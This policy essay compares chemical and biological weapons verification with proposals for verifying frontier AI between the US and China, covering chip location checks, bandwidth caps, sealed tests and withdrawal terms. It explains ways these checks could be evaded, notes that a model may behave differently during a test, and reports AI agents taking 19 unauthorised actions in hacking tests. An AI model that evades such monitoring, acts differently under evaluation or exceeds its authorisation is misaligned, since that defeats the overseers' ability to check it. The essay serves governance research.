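States have had occasions to request a challenge inspection. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. Requesting an inspection was the lawful course, but it could hardly have satisfied governments that wanted to punish the attack. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury that year, Britain chose a milder procedure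 than a challenge inspection, inviting the OPCW to confirm what the substance was, which did not require Russia to admit inspectors.

Governments probably fear a failed search most. If inspectors found nothing, the suspect would seem innocent, and the accuser might have had to reveal its intelligence to tell them where to look. The suspect could also demand an inspection in return. Supporters of the treaty reply that the right to request an inspection can deter cheating even if no one uses it. They may be right, but after almost 30 years without a request, a government might reasonably doubt that anyone will ever make one.

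The United States has weakened its duty to accept inspections. Its 1998 law implementing the treaty lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, though the treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The law also bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. China has not passed an equivalent law, but when it signed the treaty it warned against abusing inspections to infringe on members' sovereignty.

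### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then built a vast secret germ weapons programme, partly inside civilian institutes. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

The members asked a group of government experts whether checking compliance was scientifically and technically possible. The group reviewed 21 possible measures and concluded in 1993 that none would be enough alone, but that some in combination could increase confidence that states were complying. Negotiators then spent more than six years on a protocol. The draft required declarations from the most relevant laboratories, short visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations with managed access.

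On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that further changes could not save it. The United States argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. China, Russia and others objected to parts of the text, so it might have failed anyway, but only the United States rejected the whole approach. President Trump's 2025 proposal to verify the convention with AI would fill a gap for which the United States is more responsible than any other country.

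### Why chemicals and not germs?

The simplest explanation is that chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones. A chemical arsenal useful to an army weighs tonnes, and making it takes a steady supply of ingredients that inspectors can count. A biological weapon can start from a vial, and the fermenters that make vaccines can also make anthrax. A laboratory can also destroy its germs to remove the evidence, then grow more.

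Technical difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the experts had found useful measures and the draft borrowed most of its methods from the chemical treaty. Industry's attitude also mattered. American chemical companies supported the 1993 treaty partly because it restricts trade with countries that stay out, and they estimated that they could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The drug industry faced no such penalty. It also had trade secrets to protect, since a company's microbe strain can itself be the secret and a swab could be enough to steal it. Nor did the industry want to repeat the experience of 1994, when Russian officials visited Pfizer plants under a separate agreement.

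The armed forces had different interests too. By the 1990s Washington and Moscow were ready to give up their chemical weapons, which were old and expensive to store. But the United States was still running secret research on defences against germ weapons, and in September 2001 the New York Times revealed that this included building a small germ factory from commercial parts.

Frontier AI resembles both cases. Training a model takes a large stock of specialised chips, which inspectors could count much as they count tonnes of chemicals. But a trained model's weights are more like a microbe strain, because inspectors would want to test them and rivals would want to steal them. Checks on chips should therefore be easier to negotiate than checks on models.

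### Three approaches to verifying AI

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a team of Chinese and Western researchers, groups the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The first step in verification is to turn a goal into a claim that someone can check. "This model is safe" is too vague, but a verifier could test "nobody used this data centre for a training run above a certain size".

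#### Oversight

Oversight relies mostly on people, such as inspectors, auditors and staff who report violations. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras so that no chips could be removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart say countries could do this immediately if the host country allowed it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, three of which are personnel-based: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These three need the least preparation but are also the least certain, because their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese or Russian engineer who reported a violation to foreigners would risk prison, and an American one might too.

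#### Proof

Proof-based methods aim to show that a claim is true without revealing the material behind it. Lawfare describes a government running agreed code on its private data and giving a rival only the result, in a form that lets the rival confirm that the right code ran on the right data.

Modern AI chips can already seal off a computation so that even the machine's owner cannot see inside. Two governments could agree on a test, run it on a model there, and release only the score. They would also have to show that the tested model is the one in use, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. Scher and Thiergart expect minimal versions of this soon, but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. Even if the sealing worked perfectly, the value of the result would depend on how good the test's questions were.

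#### Infrastructure

Infrastructure-based methods build the checks into chips, cables and power supplies. The simplest is a location check. A server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer unless they extract the key and put it in another machine closer to the server.

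Another method limits how fast data can leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones leading out. A group that answers users' questions at 100,000 words or word fragments a second sends out roughly 400 kilobytes a second. To train a model together, groups must exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is about two terabytes, which would take 58 days at 400 kilobytes a second. Engineers can compress updates a great deal, so the limit would need a wide safety margin, and a service that produced video would need much faster links.

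In the other three layers of the six-layer report, chips could record their own activity, devices on the cables could compare traffic with declared work, and power meters could show whether the declared work explains the electricity used. All three will probably remain easy to evade until researchers solve the problems that the report lists.

### What a rival would learn

| Mechanism | What it checks | What it reveals to a rival | Main obstacle |
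|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Numbers and types of chips, layout, power supply, physical security | The host must admit foreigners |
| Location check | A chip is roughly where its owner says | The general location | Keeping the key secret |
| Records kept by the chip | What the chip ran | Potentially everything, unless the analysis stays sealed | Trusting the chip's maker |
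| Devices on the cables | Traffic matches declared work | Potentially code and data, unless the device is sealed | Both sides must trust the device |
| Power meters and re-running samples of declared work | Declared work accounts for the chips' time | Power use, plus code and data if the re-run leaks | A computing site that both sides trust |
| Slow external links | Groups of chips cannot train together | Little beyond the size of the groups | Continued monitoring of the cables |
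| Sealed test | A particular model got a particular score | The score, and possibly a weakness | Chips that resist a state's attack |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any claim | Whatever people say, including unrelated secrets | Loyalty and fear |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, makes worst-case assumptions about technology and politics and still finds that many agreements could work without speculative advances. Some could rely on existing hardware, while others would need large investments in new equipment. Scher and Thiergart likewise think verification is feasible with enough political will, though most of the methods they describe need years of research.

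Chip-based methods raise a problem of trust, because American companies design most of the leading chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in chips it sold there, after American lawmakers had proposed mandatory location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods the United States could adopt in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same tools could later help monitor international agreements. That is technically possible, but China would hardly accept that a system was neutral if Washington had built it to enforce export controls against China.

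### A month of computing

Suppose two countries agree that anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must give notice. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes that figure as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and California's frontier AI law also uses it. Suppose too that a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that run at 40% of that speed in practice.

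The site performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Quantity | From outside | With access |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | A rough estimate from power lines, cooling equipment and sales records | An exact count |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second | The maker's published figure, if the type of chip is known | Confirmation of the type |
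| 40% use | Almost nothing | Work logs, checked against power meters |
| 29 days | Whether the site was running | When each job began and ended |
| Training or something else | Almost nothing | Code, network traffic or a partial re-run |

A site of this size would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes use, so a satellite would almost certainly detect it. An outside observer who estimated the chips correctly could calculate that the site needed at least 12 days to reach the limit, even at the chips' full theoretical speed. But the observer could not tell whether the site had spent the month training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

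Access would help only if it covered nearly all of the site's work. Twenty-nine days is about 8% of a year, so a company that could explain 90% of its chips' time over a year would still have enough left for a forbidden run. A verifier would need to account for more than 92%, or nearly 97% if engineers could get close to the full theoretical speed.

Random checks like those chemical inspectors use could reduce the work of inspecting a data centre. If 5% of the racks were doing something forbidden, inspectors who chose 60 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. But software can move a job to another rack in seconds, so the host would have to freeze the jobs before the inspectors chose. The inspectors would also still need some way to recognise a forbidden job.

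Hidden sites are harder to inspect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a site as detectable if it has the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which are about as fast as those in the example. Such a site would need about 289 days to reach the limit. According to the paper, the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis that does not establish the smallest site outsiders could find, and researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment. Ten sites with 9,000 chips each could reach the limit in 32 days if they could train together at the same efficiency. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for buildings.

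The limit would also become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing. A company could comply and still build a more dangerous model each year.

### Easier to check than hacking, and harder

Large-scale AI training is easier to check than cyber operations. A hacker's tools are files that fit on a laptop, and nobody can count them. Frontier training needs buildings and power, as well as chips from very few suppliers. Belfield reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. Training also takes weeks, which gives a verifier time to notice it.

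The advantage shrinks once training ends, because a finished model can run on far fewer chips than its training needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which may make copying them easier to detect than copying smaller files, but a thief who copied them slowly could carry them out on a few disks.

Cyber operations are easier to check than AI training in one respect, because a successful attack leaves traces on the victim's network, while a secret training run leaves none outside the laboratory. Arms control has traditionally relied on physical measurements that experts can repeat. Inspectors can measure chips and electricity this way, but not intentions or dangerous skills. A model may also behave differently during a test, a problem that does not arise when inspectors use a neutron detector on a missile.

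### What governments and companies have said

None of the three governments has publicly offered to let another verify its frontier AI. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, a Californian institute that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, reads such statements as signs of a willingness to coordinate. But a country can do all of this itself, and Xi did not say that foreigners would see the results.

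In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University argues that safety claims need evidence that others can check, but objects to standards made in America. Dong cites a British finding that AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions during controlled hacking tests. American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue have also urged nuclear-style safeguards for AI, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They fear that an AI system interfering with nuclear command could leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

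Critics doubt that the American and Chinese governments can get from dialogue to inspection. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports their view that Beijing has a long record of deception in arms control and would use talks mainly to complain about export controls. Russia's record also supports their doubts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ending the inspections. Yet the Soviet Union and the United States had inspected each other's missiles because neither would have trusted the other's word, and they were much more suspicious of each other than most trading partners are today.

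#### Proposals to pace AI

Pressure for verification now comes from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to control the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. IFP, a Washington think tank, says over 1,300 people signed it. The letter asked for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. IFP wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together.

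Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification would let the US and China slow AI development without naive trust. The case for verifying before agreeing is strong, because a government that cannot check what the other is doing will assume the worst.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let established companies write rules that protect them from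 competitors.

The suspicion is fair, since Anthropic is one of the leading companies. But much of the plan needs no foreign consent, because Congress could put government evaluators in American laboratories now. The waiting period depends most on China. In 60 to 90 days, the site in the computing example could complete two or three training runs of 10²⁶ operations, so an American company would want to know that its Chinese competitors were waiting too.

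Some proposals come close to the chemical model. An article in War on the Rocks, a security website, suggests that laboratories and cloud companies keep tamper-evident records under national law. A joint technical secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. Each country's own authorities would do most of the work, which would ease the fear of spying. The article acknowledges that a real system would need other countries that host chips to take part. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise favours shared warning signs and enforceable brakes over waiting for trust. Both ideas are weak on enforcement, since neither Washington nor Beijing has ever let the other shut down anything important.

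### Terms for leaving

Governments would join such an agreement more readily if they could leave it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke argues for similar terms in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which assumes a cap on the computing used to train a model. The agreement would have a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when the cap could safely rise. Any member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

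The recommended notice period is four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. Members would therefore have time to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. Four months is not unusually short, since 28% of the 86 agreements in one comparison had notice periods of that length or less.

Other ways of ending the cap also have problems. If it expired on a known date, companies could buy chips in advance and be ready to start training the next morning. If a council of experts decided when the risk had fallen enough to end it, a government that disagreed would see the council as a limit on its sovereignty.

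An easy exit also weakens the agreement. The 100,000-chip site could do the forbidden training four times over in four months, so a member that announced its withdrawal would have to keep admitting inspectors until the withdrawal took effect. Otherwise it could use the notice period to get a head start on the training.

### Who has let inspectors in

China, Russia and the United States have accepted routine inspection of chemical sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors have worked at destruction plants in Russia and the United States and visited industrial sites in all three countries, which is evidence that each complies with this duty. The United States has undone part of its duty to admit challenge inspections by giving its president the power to refuse them. China and Russia accepted the same duty, but nobody has tested it. The treaty has also not exposed or prevented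 every violation. The agent used in Salisbury came from a family of poisons first developed in the Soviet Union, and Russia denies having any.

In 2001, the United States refused verification of the ban on biological weapons, which spared China and Russia from deciding on the final text.

None of the three has accepted or formally refused verification of frontier AI, because no government has put a specific proposal to them. Washington's rejection of centralised control would rule out a strong international inspectorate, but not necessarily reciprocal visits of the kind it once exchanged with Moscow. China's position on consent also leaves room for such visits. Counting chips at a few declared data centres, with the screens off and the host's escorts present, would require less of either government than the chemical treaty already does.
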